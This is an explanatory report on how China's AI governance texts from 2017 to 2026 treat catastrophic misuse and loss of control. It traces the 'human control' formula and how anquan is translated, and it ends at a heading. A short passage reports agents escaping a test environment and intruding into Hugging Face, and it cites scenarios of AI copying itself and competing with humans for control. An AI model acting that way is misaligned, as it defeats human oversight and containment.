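# How China's international AI proposals treat frontier and loss-of-control risk

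## What are China's international AI texts, and which risks are in question?

China's international AI texts are the proposals, statements and agreements in which the Chinese government sets out how it wants countries to govern artificial intelligence together. The best known is the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative), a short paper that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. Two longer texts came out of the World AI Conference in Shanghai: the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 (the 2025 Action Plan) and the 15-point Chair's Statement of July 2026 (the 2026 Chair's Statement). On the eve of the 2026 conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese scholars treat these texts as one series, and Tsinghua University's CISS, in *China's vision for global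 AI governance* (2026), describes the 2023 Initiative as its "normative foundation".

Much of the series concerns development: access to technology, help for poorer countries, open source, common standards, and each state's right to go its own way. Other passages deal with danger, including the demand that AI always remain under human control. Foreign governments have reason to read these passages closely. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that China is the United States' main competitor in advanced AI, and that the risks it sees and the safeguards it builds will affect the safety of systems well beyond its borders.

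### Who speaks for China

The statements with the most political weight come from Xi. He announced the 2023 Initiative and made his first public remarks on WAICO at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, as Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* records. He also gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in July 2026, which was unusual. His richest earlier remarks on AI came in study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, and outsiders saw only summaries, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the conference. Premier Li Qiang, the head of government, sometimes takes the leading role. He proposed WAICO on the government's behalf in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs (2025).

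The foreign ministry handles the daily diplomacy. Its minister, Wang Yi, signed the WAICO agreement for China, and its spokespeople answer the foreign press's questions about AI risk. In September 2026 one of them, Guo Jiakun, urged countries to strengthen safeguards promptly to prevent AI "from getting out of control" (PTI, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026).

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the central domestic body. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes, describes the CAC as China's primary online censorship office and the regulator that must review generative AI products before companies can offer them to the public. The CAC guides TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which has published three editions of an AI Safety Governance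 Framework (Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0). The Framework is a domestic document, but *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the notice of the third edition from the state news agency Xinhua, presents the earlier editions as a way of carrying out the 2023 Initiative. Since July 2026 the CAC has also had its own international proposal on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) summarises.

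The industry ministry is less visible abroad. It houses CAICT, a think tank that tests AI models, and in May 2026 it issued a domestic policy on agents with the CAC and the state economic planner, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). The NDRC and other departments also released an international cooperation plan at the 2026 conference, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026). In 2023, the science ministry sent a vice minister to Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

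The World AI Conference is a trade fair and a diplomatic meeting, with humanoid robots on display in one hall and officials speaking in another across the street. Both the 2025 Action Plan and the 2026 Chair's Statement appeared in the conference's name rather than a ministry's.

Many bodies are involved, so a paper from one of them does not necessarily represent the Chinese state's view. Sheehan reported in 2024 that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance.

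### How much weight each kind of text carries

In this field, a text's political weight often differs from its legal force. A speech by Xi creates no legal duty, but it shows officials and companies where policy is heading. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the 2026 conference and wrote about it for DigiChina, describes the speeches there as guidance that companies will interpret and may profit from following. Political weight also depends heavily on who is speaking. In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry published ethical norms that included a call to keep AI always under human control. Sheehan classes the norms as soft law from one ministry, which did not necessarily reflect the party leadership's views. Two years later almost the same words appeared in the 2023 Initiative, with Xi's name behind them. Neither document placed obligations on developers, but the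 call had now become a principle of the top leadership.

A position paper states a government's views and binds nobody, strictly speaking not even the government that wrote it. The 2023 Initiative is a position paper, and its proposals open with "we would like to suggest". It has a UN document number because Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document, but the Assembly did not vote on it.

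A chair's statement is, by diplomatic custom, the host's own account of a meeting. Guests neither sign it nor vote on it, so the host can issue one when full agreement would be slow or impossible. The English version of the 2026 text, published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), uses phrases such as "The Conference noted" and "We should". Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations attended the conference in Shanghai, but that did not make them parties to the statement's fifteen points.

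Joint declarations carry slightly more weight because each government has to endorse the text, but they can still impose no duties. China and 28 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI in November 2023, and it placed no new requirements on them. The same is true of the Shenzhen Outlook of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 member economies work by consensus and on a voluntary, non-binding basis (City News Service, *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI*, 2026).

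UN General Assembly resolutions are non-binding recommendations, but they need a vote or consensus to pass, so adoption is evidence of support beyond the sponsor. China's main success of this kind is a July 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building, not severe risk. Capacity-building here means helping developing countries with skills, infrastructure and access.

The WAICO agreement is the only treaty in the series, and so the only text that creates obligations between states, but other texts offer more on extreme risks. Stan (2026) calls it a treaty in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. It establishes an institution, which Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes as an independent intergovernmental organisation. In Xinhua's summary, its aims are cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial,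 safe and fair", and the summary contains no rule for companies that build advanced models.

### The main texts, 2017 to 2026

The chronology begins with domestic documents because later proposals borrow from them. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), an American research institute's collection of Chinese statements on severe AI risk, cites the 2017 national development plan. The Chinese government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023) contains one paragraph on AI, which refers to two earlier position papers.

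| Date | Text | Who issued it | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | Domestic plan |
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | Science ministry's expert committee | Domestic soft law |
| 2021 and 2022 | Papers on military uses of AI and on AI ethics | Chinese government | Position papers |
| February 2023 | Global Security Initiative Concept Paper | Chinese government | Position paper |
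| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative) | Xi Jinping, foreign ministry | Position paper |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | China and 28 other parties | Joint declaration |
| July 2024 | Resolution on AI capacity-building | UN General Assembly, on China's proposal | UN resolution |
| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance | World AI Conference | Conference document |
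| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Domestic, voluntary |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan (the 2025 Action Plan) | World AI Conference | Conference document |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 | Domestic, voluntary |
| 16 July 2026 | Agreement establishing WAICO | 29 founding states | Treaty |
| 17 July 2026 | Keynote at the World AI Conference | Xi Jinping | Leader's speech |
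| 17 July 2026 | The 2026 Chair's Statement | World AI Conference | Chair's statement |
| 17 July 2026 | Global cooperation initiative on AI agents | CAC and other organisations | Proposal |
| 17 July 2026 | AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan | NDRC and other departments | Government plan |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Domestic, voluntary |
| November 2026 | APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook | 21 APEC economies | Joint declaration |

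### Which risks count as severe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It matters to China in a new way now that Chinese models are close to the frontier. Catastrophic risk means a risk of mass casualties or of irreversible harm to society or humanity.

Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot stop or correct it. An official who uses the term may mean only that a single agent misbehaves. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the agent policy of May 2026 includes "operational loss of control" among the risks, and that in September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, warned of frontier models that break out of their test environments and attack real production systems. This had already happened in July, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment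 and intruded into the model repository Hugging Face. The official may also mean the most extreme scenario, described in Framework 1.0, where TC260 would not rule out a future AI that gathers resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control.

Loss of control is distinct from three related kinds of harm. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, and the danger comes from the user; the 2023 Initiative is concerned with terrorists and organised criminals. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, and engineers can still switch the system off and repair it. Social harm, such as lost jobs or discrimination, can come from systems that work as intended. These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A state can counter misuse by policing users and restricting access, while loss of control calls for tests before release, limits on what a system may do alone, and a reliable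 way to shut it down. A government can be sincerely concerned about misuse and still give little thought to loss of control.

Risks of the same kind can differ in severity. A fraudster's cloned voice and a terrorist's AI-designed pathogen are both misuse, but only the second is catastrophic. This report covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control, which official wording does not always distinguish. For example, Point 8 of the 2026 Chair's Statement concerns the threat that frontier AI poses to power grids, banks and telephone networks, but does not specify whether the attacker would be a person or the AI.

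A red line is an AI behaviour or use that governments or developers should rule out whatever its benefits. So far, mainly scientists have used the term. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers recommended a set of red lines for frontier development, and in 2025 more than 200 prominent signatories asked the UN for binding ones. The 2026 Chair's Statement uses the similar-sounding "bottom line of security" (安全底线), a stock phrase for a minimum standard, but doesn't rule out any particular behaviour with it.

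### Safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". In English-language debate on AI, "safety" usually means protection from harm that the system itself causes, and "security" means protection from hostile people such as hackers, spies and enemies of the state. Chinese readers infer the sense from context, but in an English translation it depends on which word the translator picked.

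The official English of point 7 of the 2026 Chair's Statement asks countries to be "mindful of the security risks posed by AI". The Chinese, in CCTV News' *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明（全文）* (2026), has 安全风险, "*anquan* risks". Two months later the same four characters appeared throughout TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a bilingual document that translates them as "safety risks". A diplomat who reads "security risks" will think of cyberattacks and terrorism. With "safety risks", the same sentence, which ends by demanding human control, reads as a warning about the AI systems themselves. Neither translation is wrong, since the sentence covers malicious use as well as control, but each conveys only half of its meaning. The wording can vary even within a single text. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) has "secure and controllable"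 in one paragraph and "safe, secure and controllable" in another.

"Safety" also has a political sense. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) examines a standard for generative AI that the CAC released in March 2025. The standard lists 31 "main safety and security risks", starting with violations of "core socialist values". Colville concludes that when Chinese companies promise AI safety, they mean, first of all, the political security of the regime. The standard is good evidence of what the CAC wants from chatbots inside China, but weaker evidence of what diplomats mean in a text for foreign governments.

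In July 2024, however, the party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan* in a passage on public safety that also covers food, drugs and biological hazards. Generated content came up in a different section. Sheehan infers that the leadership had large-scale physical dangers in mind, though he adds that official commentaries gave mixed signals. The surrounding sentences are a better guide to which risks are meant than the word itself, and counting "safety" and "security" in English translations is of very little use.

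### Three questions

The texts raise three questions. What have Chinese officials put on paper about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and how precisely?

The launch of the 2023 Initiative raises the question of how those passages rank against development and sovereignty. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) lists aid to developing countries and opposition to "exclusive groups" among the Initiative's "core components". The list omits human control and terrorist misuse, although both are in the Initiative itself.

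Specialists who read Xi's 2026 speech for DigiChina differ somewhat on whether the balance changed between 2023 and 2026. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", because safety used to come near the bottom of leaders' remarks. Arcesati finds the explicit mention of loss of control new, but doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A fair comparison would set speeches against speeches and conference statements against conference statements, since a stronger sentence in a weaker kind of document may not be a change.

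## What do Chinese texts mean by keeping AI under human control?

Chinese officials use two expressions for control over AI. The older one is the adjective *kekong* (可控), "controllable", which usually comes last in the series 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable, controllable". The newer one is the clause 始终处于人类控制之下, "always remain under human control". Only the newer expression specifies that humans are in control, but 人类 can mean human beings in general or humanity as a whole, so it is unclear whether control belongs to an app's user, a regulator or the species.

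Between 2017 and mid-2023 these expressions, and close variants of them, carried four meanings:

- **Personal choice:** a person's right to decide for themselves, to refuse an AI service or to stop a system.
- **Command over weapons:** soldiers' ability to direct a weapon and call it off.
- **State control:** a government's hold over a technology, its development and its supply chain.
- **Humanity's control:** people's collective ability to correct or stop a very capable AI.

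Only humanity's control over AI concerns loss of control in the severe sense. A country could put an exit button on every chatbot, keep officers in charge of every missile and make all its own chips, and still build a model that nobody could shut down.

### "Controllable" in the plans of 2017 and 2019

The State Council, China's cabinet, used the adjective "controllable" (可控) three times in its New Generation AI Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*, 2017). The first use follows a list of problems AI may cause: changes in employment, shocks to law and social ethics, invasions of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations. Because of these problems, the State Council wants AI's "safe, reliable and controllable development" (安全、可靠、可控发展). Here "controllable" describes AI's development, a process that governments steer, rather than any particular machine.

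The next use is part of an industrial strategy in which China should lead in theory, hold the commanding heights in technology, and be "safe and controllable in application" (应用上安全可控). The last use is in a passage on supervision, which requires regulators to keep AI's development within a "safe and controllable range" (安全可控范围). The same sentence gives their priorities as jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and doesn't include very capable AI. The State Council does include it among the research goals, without any warning about it. There it hopes for systems that combine human and machine intelligence and whose learning and thinking approach or surpass the human level.

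All three uses fit state control best. Another phrase in the plan is more ambiguous. In a paragraph on global governance, the State Council calls for research on shared international problems such as 机器人异化, literally the "alienation" of robots. 异化 is the Chinese term for alienation in Marx, and it is also used more loosely for something that becomes foreign or hostile to the people who made it. The phrase could mean robots turning on their makers or robots estranging workers from their work, and the plan doesn't explain it.

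State control also extends to the supply chain. The usual term is 自主可控, "independent and controllable", which describes technology for which China does not rely on foreign suppliers. The 2017 plan lists high-end chips and key equipment, where such reliance is a concern, among the areas in which China trails developed countries. The term also appears alongside safety. *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021) discusses the ethical supervision of AI, and its journal ran it under a heading that joins AI *anquan* with "independent and controllable" development. A single journal heading is thin evidence of official thinking, but it shows how easily an operator's control over a machine can be linked with securing chips that no foreign government can withhold. The word 自主 adds to the confusion because the 2017 plan uses it both for "autonomous" unmanned systems and for a self-driving platform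 that is China's own.

In June 2019, the expert committee that officials had set up to advance the plan published eight principles for responsible AI. The committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) uses "safe, controllable, reliable" in the announcement and "safe, reliable, controllable" in the principles themselves. The change in order suggests that the drafters probably did not attach a precise meaning to each word. The English version from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) uses the nouns "safety, reliability and controllability".

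The fifth principle, 安全可控 ("safe and controllable"), applies "controllable" to AI systems rather than to AI's development. Under this principle, developers should keep improving the transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability (可控性) of their systems so that others can audit, supervise and trace them. Controllability here is an engineering property, as useful to a customer as to a government inspector. The committee also repeated the 2017 plan's goal of a capacity for "safety assessment and control", using 管控 for "control", an administrative term for managing and restraining.

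Three principles later, under "agile governance", the committee asks for continuous research into the potential risks of "more advanced AI in the future" (未来更高级人工智能), to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humans. This passage refers to the risks of future systems more plainly than anything in the 2017 plan. However, it is separate from the principle on controllability and does not use the word "control".

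### The weapon that nobody can switch off

China's diplomats gave human control a more exact meaning in talks on weapons. Since 2014, members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have debated lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, by Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi, describes a lasting dispute in these talks over what form "human control" (人类控制) should take and how much of it is necessary. Governments also disagree about how to define the weapons.

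China offered a definition in April 2018. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes its five characteristics:

1. **Lethality.** The weapon can kill.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once the device has started, nobody has a way to stop it.
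4. **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims whatever the conditions, the scenario or the target.
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations".

In 2018 these characteristics defined lethal autonomous weapons in general. The Chinese government's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which the UN issued only in English, used them to define a narrower class of "unacceptable" weapons. China suggested that states could prohibit weapons with all five characteristics, on the model of an existing protocol against blinding lasers.

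Because a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, a drone that hunts people without supervision but has a working off switch would not be banned, since it lacks the third. Nor would a drone that has no off switch but can tell a tank from a bus. The working paper describes the list as "not limited to" the five, but adding conditions would make the banned class smaller, since a weapon would have to meet those as well. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University, calls the resulting line "remarkably narrow" in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) and finds it unchanged in China's contributions up to 2025.

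China's other class, "acceptable" weapons, matters more for the history of the formula. These weapons may have a high degree of autonomy but "are always under human control", which the working paper explains as meaning that people can use them in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and can suspend them at any time. They also comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. No other Chinese text before mid-2023 explains the formula so fully. The standard is modest, since it requires that people be able to interrupt an attack but doesn't require a human decision to launch each one. Mako compares it to supervision "on the loop", in which a person watches and can step in. A weapon that a soldier can stop but that cannot recognise a civilian belongs to neither of China's two classes.

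Kania suspected that China had deliberately made its definition narrow. On 13 April 2018, China's delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban only on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. In Kania's view, a definition that covers almost no weapons let China side with supporters of a ban while keeping its military options open. Mako's later evidence is consistent with this view. China has said it will support a binding treaty only if states first agree on definitions and scope, and it abstained in November 2025 when 156 states backed a UN resolution urging faster work on such a treaty.

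The demand for control may still be sincere, because a Leninist army wants command over its weapons anyway. Kania expects the Chinese military to insist on controllable weapons because its commanders centralise authority and hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom. Control also means command over weapons in China's 2024 understanding with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

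The third and fifth characteristics together describe a machine that learns beyond its makers' expectations and that nobody can turn off. This is very close to loss of control, but the definition used it to limit a prohibition to an extreme case, and China's diplomats had little reason to think anyone was about to field such a weapon. According to Kania, the 2018 paper also warned against preset premises that might "impede the development of AI technology".

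### From the user's exit to the soldier's

The full clause, "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下), appeared on 25 September 2021 in the ethical norms that the science ministry's notice *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) reproduces. It closes a paragraph of Article 3 on making AI "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信). The paragraph first says that humans should have full power to decide for themselves, with the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, to leave an interaction with AI at any time, and to halt an AI system's operation at any time (随时中止).

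Read in order, the clause sums up the rights before it, meaning that AI stays under human control because people can refuse it. Article 16 supports this reading, since it says suppliers should give users a simple way to opt out. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* likewise presented the norms as a matter of user rights and connected them with Beijing's campaign to rein in large technology companies.

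The wording goes slightly beyond personal choice, though. A customer can close an app but cannot halt the model running on the company's servers, so if "humans" have a right to halt it, someone other than the customer must exercise that right. Article 17 requires suppliers to stand ready to help "relevant parties" (相关主体) intervene in AI systems in accordance with the law, but it does not specify whether those parties are users, companies or officials. If 人类 ("humans") means humanity, the clause is also broad enough to cover a future system that resists correction. The drafters may have intended this, but they gave no sign of it.

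Less than three months later, China used the same vocabulary in weapons talks. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a position paper on military AI on 13 December 2021 (Zhu, 2021, *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*). The English text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), says that weapon systems "must be under human control" and that states must make efforts to ensure that humans can suspend them at any time. It also calls humans the "final subject of responsibility". The September norms had already included the power to halt a system at any time and the idea of final responsibility, but to protect people from unwanted services, whereas in the position paper they are meant to keep weapons from acting alone.

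A later Chinese submission to the UN on military AI, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, assigns final responsibility to humanity (人类) but requires the weapons to be controlled "by people" (由人). The word 人 suits a human operator at a console. A reader can't distinguish these two meanings in the clause in the 2021 norms or in the English phrase "human control".

In November 2022 Li Song brought another position paper to the weapons convention, this time on AI ethics in general. He told the meeting that AI should be "safe, reliable, controllable" (Xinhua, 2022). According to a machine-generated summary in the AGORA database, the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) lists human control, safety and reliability as aims for research and development. If that summary is accurate, the demand for human control had shifted to developers,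 who would have to meet it if a system could ever resist its users. Human control could equally mean here that laboratories should answer to the state.

In February 2023, Chinese texts on AI did not yet always call for human control. The Global Security Initiative paper, which the Chinese government published that month, does not mention it in the paragraph on AI.

### Zhang Jun at the Security Council

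China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, used much stronger language at a UN Security Council briefing on AI on 18 July 2023. *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), the English text of his speech, begins its recommendations by saying that AI's effects "may exceed human cognitive boundaries". Zhang said governments should prevent the technology from becoming "a runaway wild horse", and should ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that machines do not kill autonomously. He said they should also test and evaluate AI over its whole life cycle, so that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments".

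Zhang's image of a runaway horse is perhaps the least informative of these phrases. A horse has a will of its own, so the image could describe an AI that escapes its handlers, but people also use "runaway" for things without a will, such as prices. Zhang used the image under the heading of ethics, and his remedy was to gradually build up norms, laws and policies that each country adapts to its own conditions. He may therefore have meant a whole industry developing faster than governments can regulate it, which would be a problem of state control.

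"Risks beyond human control" is more informative because of the text around it. Zhang listed autonomous killing by machines separately and discussed military AI again under another heading, so the risks he meant were probably not confined to weapons. But they need not come from an AI that disobeys instructions. A financial panic set off by trading software, or a flood of forged news, might also be beyond anyone's control.

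The best evidence that control means control by humanity is how the texts describe the ability to stop an AI system. The 2021 norms list the right to halt a system after a customer's right to refuse a service. In his speech, Zhang goes beyond users opting out and describes an ability that "mankind" needs at "critical moments" and that depends on testing before and after release. He also asked leading technology companies to avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences.

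Even so, runaway AI was not the main subject of the speech. Zhang described AI as one would describe a tool, calling it a "double edged sword" and saying that whether it does good or evil depends on how people use and regulate it. He singled out misuse, including by terrorists and extremists, as the danger to international peace. He also spoke at length about developing countries' access to technology and the "exclusive small clubs" that he accused an unnamed developed country of building.

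### Early concern, or a slogan that acquired a meaning?

The table sorts the main passages by the sense their context best supports.

| Date | Wording | Best-supported sense | Other senses the wording allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 安全、可靠、可控发展 ("safe, reliable and controllable development") | State control | Humanity's control |
| April 2018 | "Impossibility for termination", with "evolution" | Command over weapons | Humanity's control |
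| June 2019 | 可控性 ("controllability" of AI systems) | None clearly | Personal choice, state control, humanity's control |
| September 2021 | 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always remains under human control") | Personal choice | State control, humanity's control |
| December 2021 | Weapon systems "under human control" | Command over weapons | None |
| August 2022 | Acceptable weapons "always under human control" | Command over weapons | None |
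| July 2023 | "Risks beyond human control"; the "stop button" | Humanity's control | State control, command over weapons |

On one reading, this history shows that Chinese officials worried about runaway AI well before most governments did. This reading draws on the references to alienated robots in 2017, a self-improving weapon in 2018 and "more advanced AI" in 2019. The word "always" in the 2021 clause also supports it slightly, because the word matters more for controlling systems that grow more capable every year than for letting users leave a chat.

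The other reading is that "human control" began as a general slogan and officials gave it this meaning only later. The contexts favour this reading. The risks that the 2017 plan ranks concern jobs and ethics. The 2021 norms explain control through a person's right to refuse or stop a service, and the 2022 working paper explains it through the laws of war and the ability to suspend an attack. None of the passages quoted here from before Zhang's speech connects "human control" with a general-purpose AI that escapes its makers. If the phrase had already stood for that fear, it would be odd for the security paper of February 2023 to omit it.

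The early-concern reading is right that some Chinese officials and advisers were thinking about the risks of advanced AI by 2019 at the latest. The expert committee wrote those risks into its principles that year, but in a separate paragraph and without the vocabulary of control. By July 2023, an official of ambassadorial rank had brought the worry and that vocabulary together. The timing suggests an outside cause. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, two weeks after the ethics paper, and by the following summer governments around the world were discussing extreme risks from AI. Drafting records from 2021 could overturn this account if they showed that the committee wrote its control clause with advanced AI in mind.

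This slogan is useful to people who draft diplomatic texts because a ministry's committee had already approved it, and it could take on a more serious meaning without any visible change of policy. The 2023 Initiative addresses the clause to AI researchers and developers, and Xi returned to the idea in his July 2026 speech. The repetition alone is weak evidence of concern about loss of control. Stronger evidence would be a passage that specifies which systems must remain under control, who must be able to stop them, and what developers must do beforehand.

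## What did the proposals of 2023 to 2025 say about severe risk?

The 2023 Initiative makes developers responsible for keeping AI under human control and lists other work they should do, but it does not specify which systems must stay under human control or who must be able to stop them. The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 and the 2025 Action Plan are even less specific. They leave out the human-control clause, although they keep much of the wording around it.

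### Eleven proposals, three of them on severe risk

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not number its proposals, so their order is only a weak guide to priority. The first four concern people-centred development, sovereignty, "AI for good" and the equal right of all countries to develop AI. Human control appears in the fifth, before privacy, discrimination, ethics and wide participation. The tenth is about technology for governing AI, and the last is about developing countries and a possible UN institution.

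The third proposal covers both misuse and military AI. After a sentence on values such as peace and democracy, it urges countries to prevent and fight the "misuse and malicious use" of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups. It doesn't specify how these groups might use AI, so the sentence applies to a fraud ring as much as to a terrorist seeking a pathogen. The proposal also says that all countries, "especially major countries", should be "prudent and responsible" in developing and using military AI. It doesn't rule out any weapons, not even the narrow class that China had called unacceptable the year before.

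The fifth proposal begins by calling for a system to test and assess AI according to its level of risk, and for rules that vary by risk level and type of system. It then calls on 研发主体 ("R&D entities") to make AI more explainable and predictable, improve the accuracy of data, ensure that AI always remains under human control, and build technology that others can review, monitor, trace and trust.

In the ethical norms of 2021, the same clause followed a person's right to refuse a service, but in the Initiative it follows predictability, and the duty falls on the people who build the system. That brings it closer to loss of control, since a developer who cannot predict what a system will do cannot be confident of stopping it. But the sentence also includes data accuracy, so it looks like a general list of good engineering practice. The Initiative defines no risk levels and attaches no consequence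 to failing a test. It also omits the "stop button" that Zhang Jun had described to the Security Council three months earlier.

The tenth proposal supports using AI to prevent AI risks, an idea that returned in 2024.

The Initiative's preamble is graver than the proposals. It describes AI's risks as "unpredictable" and AI governance as a matter that 攸关全人类命运, literally "bears on the fate of all humanity". The official English has "the future of humanity", which sounds milder, but this is probably habit and not deliberate softening, since official translators also use "future" for 命运 in the stock phrase "community with a shared future for mankind".

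### The clause disappears in July 2024

In November 2025, China (2025) submitted four of its texts, in Chinese and English, to a UN commission on science and technology. One of them, the Shanghai Declaration, reuses part of the fifth proposal in another, the 2023 Initiative. It keeps the testing system based on risk levels and the four adjectives 可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖 ("that can be reviewed, monitored, traced and trusted"). In the Initiative, these adjectives came directly after the human-control clause. The Declaration omits that clause and the sentence's subject, the developers.

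The nearest thing to it in the Declaration is "human decision-making and supervision" (人类决策与监管), which applies only to the use of AI to prevent AI risks. This condition is sensible, because an unsupervised AI safeguard could itself go wrong, but it does not cover the AI systems that pose those risks.

The second of the Declaration's five parts covers safety, but it is mostly about matters other than severe risk. In the English version, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), this part opens by attaching great importance to AI safety, "especially to data security and privacy protection", and then turns to hacking and disinformation. It still mentions terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, in a sentence that goes on to the theft and leaking of personal information, but it no longer mentions military AI.

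People at the conference did discuss worse dangers. Experts held a forum on governing frontier AI on the opening day, and the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2024) wrote in its report that practical international cooperation was needed against the "extreme risks" (极端风险) that rapid progress might cause. The Declaration, issued the same day, has no such phrase.

The English version of the Declaration could mislead readers in two ways. It is full of verbs that suggest a negotiated commitment, such as "We agree", "We resolve" and "We decide", while the Chinese mostly has 我们愿, "we are willing to", which expresses goodwill. It also translates *anquan* differently from the 2023 Initiative. The Chinese texts of both documents contain the same four nouns in the same order, 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性, but the English has "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" in 2023 and "safety, reliability, controllability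 and fairness" in 2024. Someone who read only the English might conclude that China had moved from security to safety within nine months, although the Chinese wording had not changed.

### What other governments would accept

Three days before the Declaration, the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity-building without a vote. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that the United States supported it. The resolution's safety wording is general. The preamble of *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024) recognises that "improper or malicious" design, development, deployment and use of AI, for example "without adequate safeguards", could pose "potential risks and challenges". The first operative paragraph lists "minimizing its risks" among the aims of cooperation.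 The resolution expressly excludes military AI.

The resolution says AI systems should be "safe, secure and trustworthy". That wording comes from an American-led resolution that the Assembly had adopted in March 2024 with China among the co-sponsors, and it differs from the usual Chinese series. "Reliable" appears in a longer list of qualities, along with "explainable" and "ethical", but "controllable", China's favourite safety adjective, is absent from the only text in this group that the whole UN membership had to accept. The adopted wording doesn't show whether China's diplomats asked for "controllable".

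This resolution is weak evidence of indifference to severe risk. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, described it and the American resolution as complementary, with the American one "more general" and the Chinese one "more focused on capacity building" (China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024)).

On 27 September 2024 China issued an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, the last of whose five goals is to "ensure AI safety, reliability and controllability". Under that goal, the plan calls for fairness and non-discrimination, for interoperable risk assessment frameworks and standards under the UN, and for countries to assess the risks of AI research and applications together. Assessing risks at the research stage could catch a dangerous system before its release. But the text under the goal doesn't mention stopping or correcting an AI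 system, even though the heading includes "controllability". The ten actions China promises are mainly training, infrastructure and data, and only the last includes exchanges on testing and risk.

The translation of *anquan* (安全) in this plan is inconsistent. The paragraph on the fifth goal twice has 安全风险 ("safety risks" or "security risks") in the Chinese but only "risk" or "risks" in the English. In the tenth action, *anquan* is translated as "safety and security".

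### Point 10 of the 2025 Action Plan

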